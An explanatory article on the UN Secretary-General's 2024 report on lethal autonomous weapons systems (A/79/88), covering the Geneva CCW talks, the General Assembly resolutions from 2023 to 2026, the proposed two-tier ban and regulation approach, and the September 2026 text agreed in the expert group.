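# The UN Secretary-General's 2024 Report on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (A/79/88)

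## What is the report, and why did the General Assembly ask for it?

*Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (A/79/88) is a report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres submitted to the General Assembly in the summer of 2024. The Assembly had asked for it in resolution 78/241 of December 2023, after nearly ten years of talks in Geneva had produced no treaty. The report briefly summarises what governments think about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which find and attack targets by themselves, and then gives 160 pages of replies from governments and other organisations. The report is not binding, but in its last section Guterres concludes that states should agree a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot be used lawfully, and to regulate all others.

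### The weapons and the law

States had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapons system when the report came out. Some work from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) definition, which describes a weapon that, once activated, is designed to select and engage targets without further human intervention. A person still activates the weapon and may choose the area it searches and the kind of object it looks for, but its sensors and software determine the specific target and the timing of the strike.

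The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch notes in *Killer Robots* (2024) that some such weapons have existed for years, within narrow limits on where and for how long they operate. Several states told the UN that the definition should exclude automatic anti-aircraft and missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades. States also disagree about the word "lethal" and about whether a weapon needs artificial intelligence to count.

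International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already limits what an attacker may do with any weapon. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target combatants and military objectives, but never civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Under the rule of precautions, attackers must take feasible steps beforehand to check the target and spare civilians. IHL also forbids weapons that by their nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.

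These rules apply to autonomous weapons too, and the states that replied to the UN accepted this. But a commander has to judge whether a particular attack is proportionate, and with an autonomous weapon must do so before knowing exactly what it will hit, or when. No treaty deals specifically with this situation, so governments can agree that the existing rules apply and still disagree about what they require.

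### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

States have used the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) as the forum for settling such differences. The CCW is a framework treaty whose main text sets general terms and whose protocols set the rules on particular weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2024), one of the Assembly's regular resolutions on the treaty, lists protocols on incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war, among others. Several states want a further protocol on autonomous weapons, which would fit this structure.

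The parties began with informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At their 2016 review conference they set up a standing body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the GGE is a meeting of national delegations, open to every party to the treaty. Its best-known product is a list of 11 non-binding guiding principles from 2019.

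The GGE takes decisions by consensus, so any one party can block a text by objecting. Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and is not a neutral observer, blames a handful of major military powers for repeatedly using this rule to block negotiations on a treaty. The rule has also blocked smaller, procedural decisions. According to the *Final report* (2023) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW, the parties could not confirm their rules of procedure that November because they did not reach consensus. A year later, Russia would accept the rules only with restrictions on observers, and the whole annual meeting had to be held informally, as Varella (2024) describes in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*.

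Defenders of consensus reasonably argue that it keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations, and that a treaty without those states would not restrict those weapons.

The November 2023 meeting agreed on a new mandate for the GGE. The Group was to "consider and formulate" the elements of an instrument, agreeing on them by consensus and "without prejudging its nature". That last phrase made agreement possible, because an "instrument" could be a treaty or only a political declaration, and governments on both sides could accept the task without changing their position. The previous year's mandate had spoken only of "possible measures", so this was a small step forward. Human Rights Watch points out that the new mandate gave the Group no authority to negotiate a protocol. The Group would meet for ten days a year, finish preferably before the end of 2025, and report to the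 treaty's Seventh Review Conference in 2026.

### How resolution 78/241 came about

By then the supporters of a treaty had opened a second front in New York. The General Assembly gives every UN member a vote and decides by majority, so no single state can stop a resolution there. (Its resolutions are recommendations; the Assembly cannot make a treaty bind anyone.)

Guterres first named 2026 as the deadline for a treaty in a July 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace* (Human Rights Watch, 2023). He repeated the deadline on 5 October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President* demands a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning algorithms. The two asked for limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering where, when and for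 how long forces use them, the types of target and the scale of force. They also wanted people to be able to supervise these weapons and switch them off in time. They argued that the general rules of IHL were not enough because states read them differently. They renewed the appeal in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

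In October 2023 Austria submitted a draft resolution to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. It had 27 sponsors at first, including Austria, and 43 by the vote. The draft was much milder than the appeal. It set no deadline and, as Stop Killer Robots conceded in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), did not call for negotiations. It also referred the issue back to Geneva, stressing the urgent need to address the concerns "in particular through" the GGE.

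The UN General Assembly requested the report in paragraph 2 of its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). It asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on LAWS, including on ways to address the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was then to submit a substantive report "reflecting the full range of views received", with the views in an annex. Paragraph 3 extended the request for views to international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the following year.

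The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

Russia gave the fullest reasons for opposing the draft, according to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Its delegate called the GGE the only proper forum and said the draft was an attempt to undermine it. He also said the text dwelt on the risks of these weapons and left out the benefits, such as making fewer errors than human operators. He argued that existing law was sufficient and said Russia opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. India's objection was narrower. Its delegate said that parallel mandates duplicate effort and resources, and that the CCW was the place to balance military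 necessity against humanitarian concerns, according to the United Nations' press summary, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The summary includes no explanation from Belarus, Mali or Niger.

Several abstainers also worried about opening a second forum. China thought a new discussion in the Assembly would do harm, and complained that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". Israel warned against a parallel forum. Iran objected, among other things, to the lack of a clear definition and to the mention of human rights.

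The committee also voted paragraph by paragraph. Paragraph 2, which requested the report, passed by 150 votes to 0, with 16 abstentions, including Russia's and South Africa's. South Africa supported the resolution as a whole, but its delegate said that the CCW's parties had already made their views known and that the report would cost a substantial sum. Russia, Belarus and Mali voted against paragraph 3, the invitation to civil society and other outsiders.

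A yes vote committed a government to very little. The United States voted in favour but told the committee that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, and that it would not support a process parallel to the GGE. South Korea also voted yes, but called an "arbitrary deadline" unhelpful. The 164 states that voted yes were willing to see a report written, but they did not all support a treaty.

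The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Niger had moved from opposition to abstention, and Madagascar and South Sudan from support to abstention. The drop from 164 votes in favour to 152 was due more to members not voting than to members changing position. The official voting record, also titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023), lists 26 members as not voting, including five that had co-sponsored the draft.

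### How the UN compiled and worded the report

On 1 February 2024 the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a formal note to all member and observer states asking for their views, with similar letters to the organisations named in paragraph 3. It printed the replies that arrived by 25 May in the annexes and posted later ones only on its website. The report is dated 1 July 2024, but the UN did not release it until 6 August, according to *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (Klare and Liang, 2024), an article for the Arms Control Association in Washington.

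The report has a one-page introduction followed by parts that differ considerably in authority. Sections II to VI summarize only what states wrote. Section VII, six paragraphs long, gives the Secretary-General's own observations and conclusions. The replies follow, with those of states and the European Union in Annex I. The arguments of the ICRC and the campaign groups appear only in Annex II. A sentence from A/79/88 may therefore be a paraphrase of some unnamed governments, the opinion of Guterres, or the official position of one state.

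The summary does not attribute views to named states or give the number of states that hold them. It uses the phrases "States noted", "many States", "several States" and "the view was expressed" without defining them. The last is the vaguest and may represent a single reply. This follows from the Assembly's request for the full range of views, which includes opinions held by only one government.

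The words "many" and "several" in the summary are not a reliable scale of support. In the summary, "several States" call for negotiations on a binding instrument, "several States" consider existing law sufficient, and "many States" regard the GGE as the appropriate forum. Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, went through the replies individually. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) reports 35 submissions clearly in favour of negotiating a binding instrument and 27 that treated the CCW as the preferable or an appropriate forum, so the summary used "several" for the larger group and "many" for the smaller. The researchers worked from a slightly different set of replies and may have sorted borderline cases differently from the UN's drafters, but the mismatch is enough to show that readers can't tell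 how widely states hold a view without counting the replies in the annexes.

### How many replied?

Counts of the replies differ. Klare and Liang refer to 73 states and 33 civil society organisations. Automated Decision Research found 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. Of those 58, 49 came from individual states. The report's contents pages give lower figures than either source.

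| Replies from | Annexes of A/79/88 | Automated Decision Research |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | 43 | 49 |
| Groups of states, conferences and regional bodies | 3 | 9 |
| Others (ICRC, civil society and so on) | 29 | 33 |
| Total | 75 | 91 |

Late replies probably explain most of the gap between the columns, because Automated Decision Research counted everything the UN had received by August. Its list includes individual replies from three of the six extra states, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Brazil and Chile, that are not in the annexes. It also includes a Caribbean Community declaration and the chair's summary of a conference Austria hosted in April 2024, neither of which has its own entry in the annexes.

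The figure of 73 states seems to include states covered by joint replies. The annexes contain one joint reply from 22 Ibero-American states and another from a group of 14, and many of the signatories also wrote separately. Counting each signatory once raises the 43 to 60. The European Union's reply covers 14 more members that sent none of their own, which makes 74, or 73 without Palestine, a UN observer rather than a member. That matches Klare and Liang's figure, though they do not explain how they reached it. Their figure of 33 civil society organisations equals the 91 minus the 58, but that remainder also includes the ICRC and a UN special rapporteur.

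By any of these counts, most of the UN's 193 members did not submit a reply of their own. The annexes contain replies from only two of the five states that voted no in the First Committee (India and Russia) and two of the eight that abstained (China and Israel). They contain none from Iran or Türkiye, which Human Rights Watch lists among the states investing heavily in autonomous weapons.

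## Which weapons would be banned, and which regulated?

According to the UN report's summary, "many States" support a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. The replies show that this approach appeals to governments that disagree about much else. The European Union wants states to commit not to develop, produce or use any weapon in the prohibited group. China, which had abstained on the resolution, suggested dividing LAWS into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" systems. Under its suggestion, a legal instrument would prohibit the unacceptable ones, as the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers prohibits those lasers, and states would take steps to reduce the risks of the acceptable ones.

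Of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states, Stop Killer Robots counted 47 that supported some form of prohibition or regulation. They differ on which weapons to ban, and their tests can give different results for the same weapon. The EU asks whether forces can use a weapon in accordance with international law. Bulgaria, a self-described "strong proponent" of the approach, also asks whether the weapon operates "completely outside human control" and outside a responsible chain of command.

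### Weapons that states want to prohibit

According to the summary, many states called for a ban on systems that operate completely outside human control and on "those that could not be operated" in line with international humanitarian law. The word "those" makes it fairly clear that the states meant two classes of weapon.

The summary then lists seven features that would make lawful use impossible. Three come directly from existing law: the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, its purpose is to attack civilians or civilian objects, or it causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In the next two, the weapon cannot tell combatants from civilians, or cannot determine whether damage to civilian objects would be excessive. In the last two, people cannot reliably predict, understand or explain the weapon's effects, or cannot limit and control them.

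If read literally, the two features that concern the machine's own abilities would ban weapons that few governments intend to give up. A missile-defence system, for example, cannot weigh civilian damage against military advantage; its crew does that when deciding where and when to switch it on. Austria's reply avoids this problem by treating IHL as a set of duties for people. Austria would prohibit systems whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, regardless of what the machine can judge for itself.

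"Several States" also wanted to prohibit systems designed to target humans directly. Austria's version would ban systems that select and attack people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person", which leaves room to argue that some systems could select and attack people without violating their dignity.

### Limits on all other weapons

The summary lists many limits for weapons that would not be banned, without ranking them. At least one state pointed out that autonomy is a matter of degree, so the right limits would depend on the weapon, its surroundings and its user.

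One proposal would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military objectives "by nature". A tank qualifies wherever it is. A civilian lorry can become a lawful target if an army uses it to carry ammunition, but a sensor that recognises the shape of a lorry cannot detect how it is being used. Other proposals would limit the duration, area and scale of a weapon's operation, and the number of attacks it may make. Chile recommended avoiding urban and densely populated areas altogether, according to Stop Killer Robots' summary of its reply.

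Some states wanted a person to approve "any decision to use force". This could amount to a ban if it means approving each strike, because the weapon would then no longer be autonomous in the ICRC's sense. If approval at launch is enough, the rule adds little to what commanders already do. The summary does not make clear which the states meant. It also mentions human approval for any change to the length, area or scale of a mission, and mechanisms for a weapon to destroy or deactivate itself.

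The remaining proposals mostly apply before a weapon reaches the battlefield. States would test it rigorously in the conditions where they expect to use it, assess its risks, train its operators and keep a register of such systems. They would also review whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances, as Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to do for any new weapon. But no rule specifies how to conduct these legal reviews or requires governments to publish the results, and a weapon that behaves unpredictably is hard to review.

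Several states also suggested that a treaty would need a technical annex that the parties would update regularly, national laws to put the treaty into effect, government reports on compliance, and procedures for monitoring, investigating violations and providing redress.

### What Guterres concluded

Guterres's own conclusions, in paragraphs 88 to 93, are firmer than the summary. In paragraph 88 he sees "widespread recognition" of the harm LAWS could do and widespread concern that they may strain or even erode existing law. In paragraph 89 he finds widespread recognition that human control is essential for accountability, legal compliance and ethical decisions. The tally by Stop Killer Robots partly supports this finding, since 36 of the 58 submissions supported a standard of human control. He also says that international law should ban "machines that have the power and discretion to take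 human lives", which he calls politically unacceptable and morally repugnant.

In paragraph 90, Guterres calls for a treaty by 2026 that would prohibit LAWS "that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used" lawfully under IHL, and regulate the rest. He ends the paragraph by describing the autonomous targeting of humans as "a moral line that must not be crossed".

Guterres does not choose a forum for the negotiations. In paragraph 91, he urges the parties to the CCW to fulfil the GGE's mandate as soon as possible, and asks other states to join the convention or at least attend as observers. In paragraph 92, he encourages the General Assembly to continue its discussions and suggests informal consultations, which states later held. Human Rights Watch quoted his description of the Assembly as "a venue for inclusive discussions" while arguing that states should move the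 talks out of Geneva, which Guterres did not recommend.

In paragraph 93, the Secretary-General asks states to apply existing IHL and human rights law in full, whether or not the treaty is adopted. He also asks them to ratify the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols and the main human rights treaties if they have not done so.

### One ban, two or three?

Paragraph 90, the part of the report that campaigners and diplomats quote most readily, is ambiguous. It could describe a single class of weapons that both function without human control and cannot be used lawfully. It could also describe two classes, as the states' proposals do, so that meeting either condition would be enough for a ban.

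The grammar suggests a single class, because both conditions attach to the same noun and there is no "those" to separate them. But Guterres probably meant two classes. He has just called for urgent action to preserve human control, without limiting that call to weapons that are also unlawful. The single-class reading also has the odd result that a weapon nobody could use lawfully would be regulated rather than banned if a person supervised it. Still, a negotiator who wanted a narrow ban could quote the sentence in support.

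How much this matters depends on whether IHL itself requires human control. Canada told the UN that weapons operating without a degree of human control would not comply with IHL. On that view, both readings prohibit every uncontrolled weapon and differ only over supervised weapons that are unlawful for some other reason. According to Stop Killer Robots' summary, Australia argued in its reply that IHL does not expressly require human control. Some uncontrolled weapons could then be lawful under IHL, and these would be prohibited under a two-class ban but only regulated under a single-class one.

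Taken literally, paragraph 89's call to ban machines with the power and discretion to take lives would also cover machines that people supervise closely. Guterres probably did not intend that, because his appeals in 2023 and 2025 included a qualifier that the 2024 report omits. The joint appeal of October 2023, published by the ICRC, refers to machines that take lives "without human involvement". In May 2025 he again called for a ban, this time on machines that take lives "without human control", according to Scoop's *‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant’* (2025).

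Guterres also does not explain whether the "moral line" is a third ban. He could mean that the treaty should prohibit every autonomous weapon that targets people, or he could be giving a moral reason for the prohibition he has just described. Stop Killer Robots stressed the stronger meaning, using the moral line as the subheading of *Next steps for treaty on killer robots laid out* (2024). Guterres and Spoljaric used almost the same phrase in their renewed appeal on the ICRC website in August 2026, and again did not list the weapons they wanted to prohibit. However, an ICRC official, Laurent Gisel, told reporters that weapons directly targeting people should be one of two prohibited categories, according to Larson's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026).

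If the moral line is a ban, Guterres goes much further than most governments' submissions. Stop Killer Robots found that only 12 of the 58 submissions mention the need to prohibit systems that target people. Some submissions speak for groups of states, so the number of governments may be higher. But the campaign wants this ban and had no reason to undercount supporters. "Several States" told the UN that it is unethical for machines to target humans, which is a weaker position than asking for a treaty to forbid it.

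### The Red Cross reply and draft Protocol VI

The ICRC's reply is much more precise. The annex summarizes it, and the ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) gives the full text with reasons for each rule. The ICRC proposes two prohibitions, each covering development, production, possession and transfer as well as use.

One of the bans the ICRC proposes is on unpredictable weapons. A weapon would be illegal unless its user can understand, predict and explain how it will work in normal or expected circumstances, especially what will trigger it to use force, and can also predict and limit its effects as IHL requires. The ICRC has in mind systems whose machine-learning software works in ways users cannot follow, or changes after an attack has begun. It also mentions swarms, whose members may together behave in ways nobody planned.

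The ICRC would also prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or those whose "target profile" represents people. A target profile is the general description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings, such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. The ICRC's practical argument is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. A soldier who was a lawful target at launch may since have surrendered or been wounded, and a weapon using a general profile is unlikely to detect the change. The ICRC's ethical argument is that killing by a machine process undermines the victim's dignity and the attacker's human agency.

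All other autonomous weapons would face limits similar to those in the states' menu. These weapons could attack only targets that are military objectives by nature, and only within limits on place, time, situation and number of attacks. As far as feasible, a person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off in time. Where that is impossible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup for that mechanism. The ICRC (2026) was still asking for the same two prohibitions in March 2026.

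This design largely avoids the argument over human control. The ICRC holds that IHL requires control over a weapon's *effects* in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon at every stage. It therefore does not insist that the words "human control" appear in the treaty as a separate requirement.

The United Nations' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by contrast, depends on the term "meaningful human control". Eleven parties to the CCW, including Argentina, Costa Rica and the Philippines, backed the draft. It defines the term as the threshold of human judgment and intervention needed to keep people responsible for decisions about force, and to let operators supervise a weapon and stop it. It does not say how much of either meets that threshold.

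Its prohibition has the same problem with "and" as paragraph 90, but more clearly. Article 3 prohibits a weapon if its designers intend its autonomous functions for attacks outside meaningful human control, "and" if its use does not comply with IHL principles or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, this bans only weapons that meet both conditions. Yet the sponsors support a broad ban, and the joint reply that 14 of them sent to Guterres refers to weapons without meaningful human control "or" in breach of international law. They had already revised the draft in May 2023, separating the prohibitions from the regulations and rewording the text on human control.

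The 2022 text has no separate ban on targeting people. It does contain duties that the ICRC's list lacks, including a rule against data sets that perpetuate social bias, a new review when self-learning changes a weapon's effects, and annual reports and conferences.

### Three weapons compared

An illustrative example shows where the proposals part company. The details of the three weapons are hypothetical.

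- **Ship's missile interceptor.** The crew switches it on when it expects an attack. The system detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself while the crew watches, ready to turn it off.
- **Loitering munition.** This is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It attacks only armoured vehicles, within a set area, for one hour, and then destroys itself. Its operators have no contact with it after launch.
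- **Anti-personnel drone.** It searches for people whose shape, heat and movement match a sensor profile, and attacks them. Nobody supervises it or can call it back.

| Weapon | Paragraph 90 as a single class | Paragraph 90 as two classes | ICRC proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile interceptor | Regulated | Regulated | Regulated |
| Loitering munition | Regulated | Regulated if limits set before launch count as human control; otherwise prohibited | Regulated |
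| Anti-personnel drone | Prohibited only if no lawful use is possible | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The interceptor is the easy case. People oversee it, it can operate lawfully, and its targets are military objects. The ICRC counts missile defences as autonomous weapons, but several states want the treaty's definition to exclude them, partly because these systems use algorithms that follow fixed rules rather than probabilities. If the definition did exclude them, the treaty would not apply to the interceptor.

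The munition could attack tanks lawfully in an empty desert, so the single-class reading does not prohibit it. Under the two-class reading, whether it is banned depends on whether its operators exercised human control by choosing the area, time and type of target. The ICRC would allow it under strict conditions, including predictable behaviour and a backup for its self-destruct mechanism. The strike would probably kill the vehicle's crew, but the ICRC's anti-personnel ban does not apply because the target profile represents a vehicle. It is much less clear whether the strike crosses Guterres's moral line.

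The single-class reading leaves a loophole for the drone, because its owner could argue that it is lawful where only enemy fighters are present. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of violations, but that risk does not prove that lawful use is impossible. The 2022 version of draft Protocol VI has a similar loophole, although its reference to public conscience gives opponents of the drone another argument.

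If a person supervises the drone and can switch it off, it no longer functions "without human control or oversight". Under either reading of paragraph 90, its legality would then depend on whether anyone can use it lawfully. The ICRC would still prohibit it because it targets people. According to Larson, experts know of no confirmed case so far of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans.

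### Are these weapons already illegal?

Several states told the UN that existing law already prohibits any weapon that cannot comply with IHL. A new ban on such weapons would seem to add little. The United Nations (2023) published draft articles from a US-led group that start from the same position. The opening article presents existing law as already prohibiting autonomous weapons that by their nature cannot be used lawfully.

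The objection is strong if paragraph 90 describes a single class of weapons. Every weapon that meets both conditions is already unlawful, so the treaty would not make the use of any additional weapon illegal. It could still be useful by giving governments a common test for their own weapons, which they now judge by their own methods and usually in private. It could also prohibit making and selling a weapon, while much of IHL is about how forces use it. The US-led group itself saw some value in spelling out what existing law requires.

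The objection is weaker against the other proposals. A two-class ban would also prohibit uncontrolled weapons that might otherwise be lawful. The ICRC accepts that IHL already prohibits some autonomous weapons, such as inherently indiscriminate ones, but its proposed ban on targeting people would apply even if an attacker could show that a particular strike was otherwise legal. The limits on permitted weapons would also change the law. Today an autonomous weapon may attack a civilian lorry full of ammunition if the attack meets the other rules of IHL. If states restricted these weapons to military objectives by nature, that attack would become illegal for an autonomous weapon but remain legal for a pilot.

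## What did the General Assembly and the Geneva talks do after the report?

The General Assembly held two days of talks on the report in New York in May 2025, then left the next step to the talks in Geneva. The parties to the CCW agreed on a text there in September 2026, but in November they did not agree to negotiate a treaty. States have therefore missed Guterres's 2026 target for a treaty, and no UN body has a clear mandate to negotiate one.

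### Resolution 79/62 and its limits

The United Nations record of the First Committee's autumn 2024 session shows that the committee had the report before it when Austria and 26 co-sponsors proposed a second resolution on LAWS. The committee approved the draft on 5 November by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 2 December as resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations voting record. The Assembly noted the report with appreciation and decided to hold "open informal consultations" on it in 2025.

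The terms of those consultations were a compromise. The consultations had to support the GGE's mandate, which reassured governments that feared a rival forum, but delegates in New York were also to discuss aspects of the report that the GGE had not covered in detail.

The resolution did not open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch (2024) attributes this to vigorous opposition from a few states, notably the United States. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots similarly blames a small number of "highly-militarised states" that demanded a narrower text. Both organisations campaign for a treaty, but Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director of disarmament and one of the people closest to the draft, also wanted more than the two days of talks the final text allowed and a more explicit focus on writing international rules,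 according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024).

The opponents had no veto in the Assembly, but the sponsors seem to have preferred a mild resolution with very wide support to a strong one that split the membership. The United States neither voted against the resolution nor abstained, so it probably got a text it could accept.

Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution. North Korea had abstained in 2023, while India moved from opposition to abstention. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine also abstained, which was more surprising because none of them had abstained or voted against a year earlier. Five of the six, all but Ukraine, signed a statement the following May saying that talks outside the GGE would set the work back, so their abstentions may have reflected that concern rather than sympathy with Russia.

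### Two days in New York

The consultations took place at UN headquarters on 12 and 13 May 2025. Officials from 96 countries, about half the UN's membership, attended, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025). At least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW, so they could observe the GGE but had no part in its decisions.

The agenda followed the report closely. An official from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs presented A/79/88 after video messages from Guterres and Spoljaric and a briefing by the GGE's chair. Delegates then held separate sessions on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical considerations, the five headings under which the Assembly had asked for views in 2023. A final session covered regional conferences and other initiatives.

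#### What the discussion added

Human rights law was the clearest addition to the discussion. The GGE works within a treaty on weapons in armed conflict and has focused on IHL, which does not govern ordinary policing. In New York, Algeria said that autonomous weapons "fundamentally challenge the right to life by removing human judgement" from decisions to use lethal force. El Salvador and Ireland raised similar concerns.

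Policing came up in the briefing on Annex II, which contains the non-government replies. Stop Killer Robots' *Speech Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SGs report* (2025) covers threats to peaceful assembly and dignity, and cites Amnesty International's argument that police use weapons almost entirely to apply force to people. On that reasoning, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would leave police with few lawful uses for autonomous weapons, while armies could still use them against missiles or tanks.

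The human rights approach also changed the discussion of accountability. Austria, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Guatemala were among the countries worried that nobody might be legally responsible for an unlawful attack. The GGE had mainly discussed how to keep commanders and operators responsible. The Annex II briefing added the victim's right to a remedy. If an operator could not have foreseen what the weapon would do, a court may be unable to convict anyone, and Human Rights Watch sees significant legal obstacles to holding programmers and developers responsible under civil law. Victims could be left without justice or compensation.

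The sessions also covered proliferation and ethics. In resolution 79/62 the Assembly had expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to non-state groups. IHL does little to address these concerns, because it regulates how parties fight, not who acquires weapons or how readily they go to war. On ethics, the Annex II briefing made a broader claim than the legal arguments support, that a machine cannot recognise the value of human life and so its use of force would be dehumanising in both war and policing. If so, making the weapon more accurate would not remove the objection.

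Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reports that most participating states and civil society groups strongly supported a binding instrument. Only "several" wanted a ban on weapons that can target people or that cannot operate under meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch found that most states calling for a treaty wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. Similarly, few governments asked for a ban on targeting people in their written replies of 2024. Both organisations want a treaty, however, and the governments that came to New York may have been keener on one than those that stayed away.

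#### Objections to a second forum

Australia delivered the main objection on behalf of 21 states, including Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It warned that a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards" (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). The states argued that the GGE had the necessary military, technical and legal expertise, had made progress in March, and offered the best chance of a result every state could accept. They saw the New York meeting mainly as an opportunity to tell other countries about the GGE and invite them to join the CCW, which Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago had recently joined.

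These states objected to the forum, but not all of them opposed new rules. Bulgaria, for example, supports the two-tier approach. The objection to the forum holds only if the GGE can finish its work, and any one party can prevent that.

Austria (2025) took a middle position and called the New York discussion an "important bridge" between the Assembly and Geneva. It too encouraged states to join the CCW or attend as observers.

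#### An incomplete record

The meeting made no decisions, and its public record is limited. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, lists statements, briefings and closing remarks on its page for the consultations, but no official summary. Under the five thematic sessions, it lists statements from only Austria, Costa Rica and Kiribati. The remarks by Algeria and El Salvador are known from Human Rights Watch's account. A government that wants to build on the discussion therefore has to rely largely on campaigners' notes, such as *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*, which Acheson (2025) introduced for Reaching Critical Will.

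### The resolutions of 2025 and 2026

Austria and 30 co-sponsors brought a third resolution on autonomous weapons to the First Committee, which approved it on 6 November 2025. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) expresses regret that the resolution only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or how. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations record.

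By then the Assembly's attention had moved from the report to the GGE's draft. In the preamble of resolution 80/57, the Assembly recalled its two earlier resolutions and called the GGE's rolling text "a significant milestone". It also kept the report's central recommendation, but in a weaker form. In 2024 it had noted Guterres's repeated calls "to urgently conclude negotiations" on a binding instrument, whereas in 2025 it noted his calls "to commence" them. Both versions mention the two-tier approach, but the second no longer suggests that states were close to finishing.

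The Assembly's requests to Geneva, by contrast, became stronger. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The First Committee votes were as follows.

| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
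| 2024 | Two days of consultations on the report | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | The CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support stayed at around 160 states as the request grew from a report to negotiations. This is a real change, although governments could again vote yes without wanting a treaty because the text used the word "instrument".

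The opposition also changed. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution in 2026. Israel had abstained in 2024, and the United States had neither abstained nor voted against. India, which voted against in 2023, did not do so in 2026. Russia and the United States, now both opposed, each had a veto in the Geneva talks.

### The September 2026 text

Throughout this period, the GGE worked on its own draft, a rolling text of possible elements that the Netherlands, as chair, first presented in 2024 and revised from session to session. Supporters of a treaty gradually adopted this draft as their starting point. In September 2025, Brazil told the GGE on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, 76 states held that view, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over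 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but still far from a consensus.

Guterres and Spoljaric tried to add pressure with a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, just before the GGE's last session. They described the Group's work as "an ideal basis" for negotiations and warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

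The session ran from 31 August into early September, and on 5 September the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, announced that 128 states had reached consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP story carried by The Express Tribune, described the result as a text defining LAWS and a first step towards possible treaty talks. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

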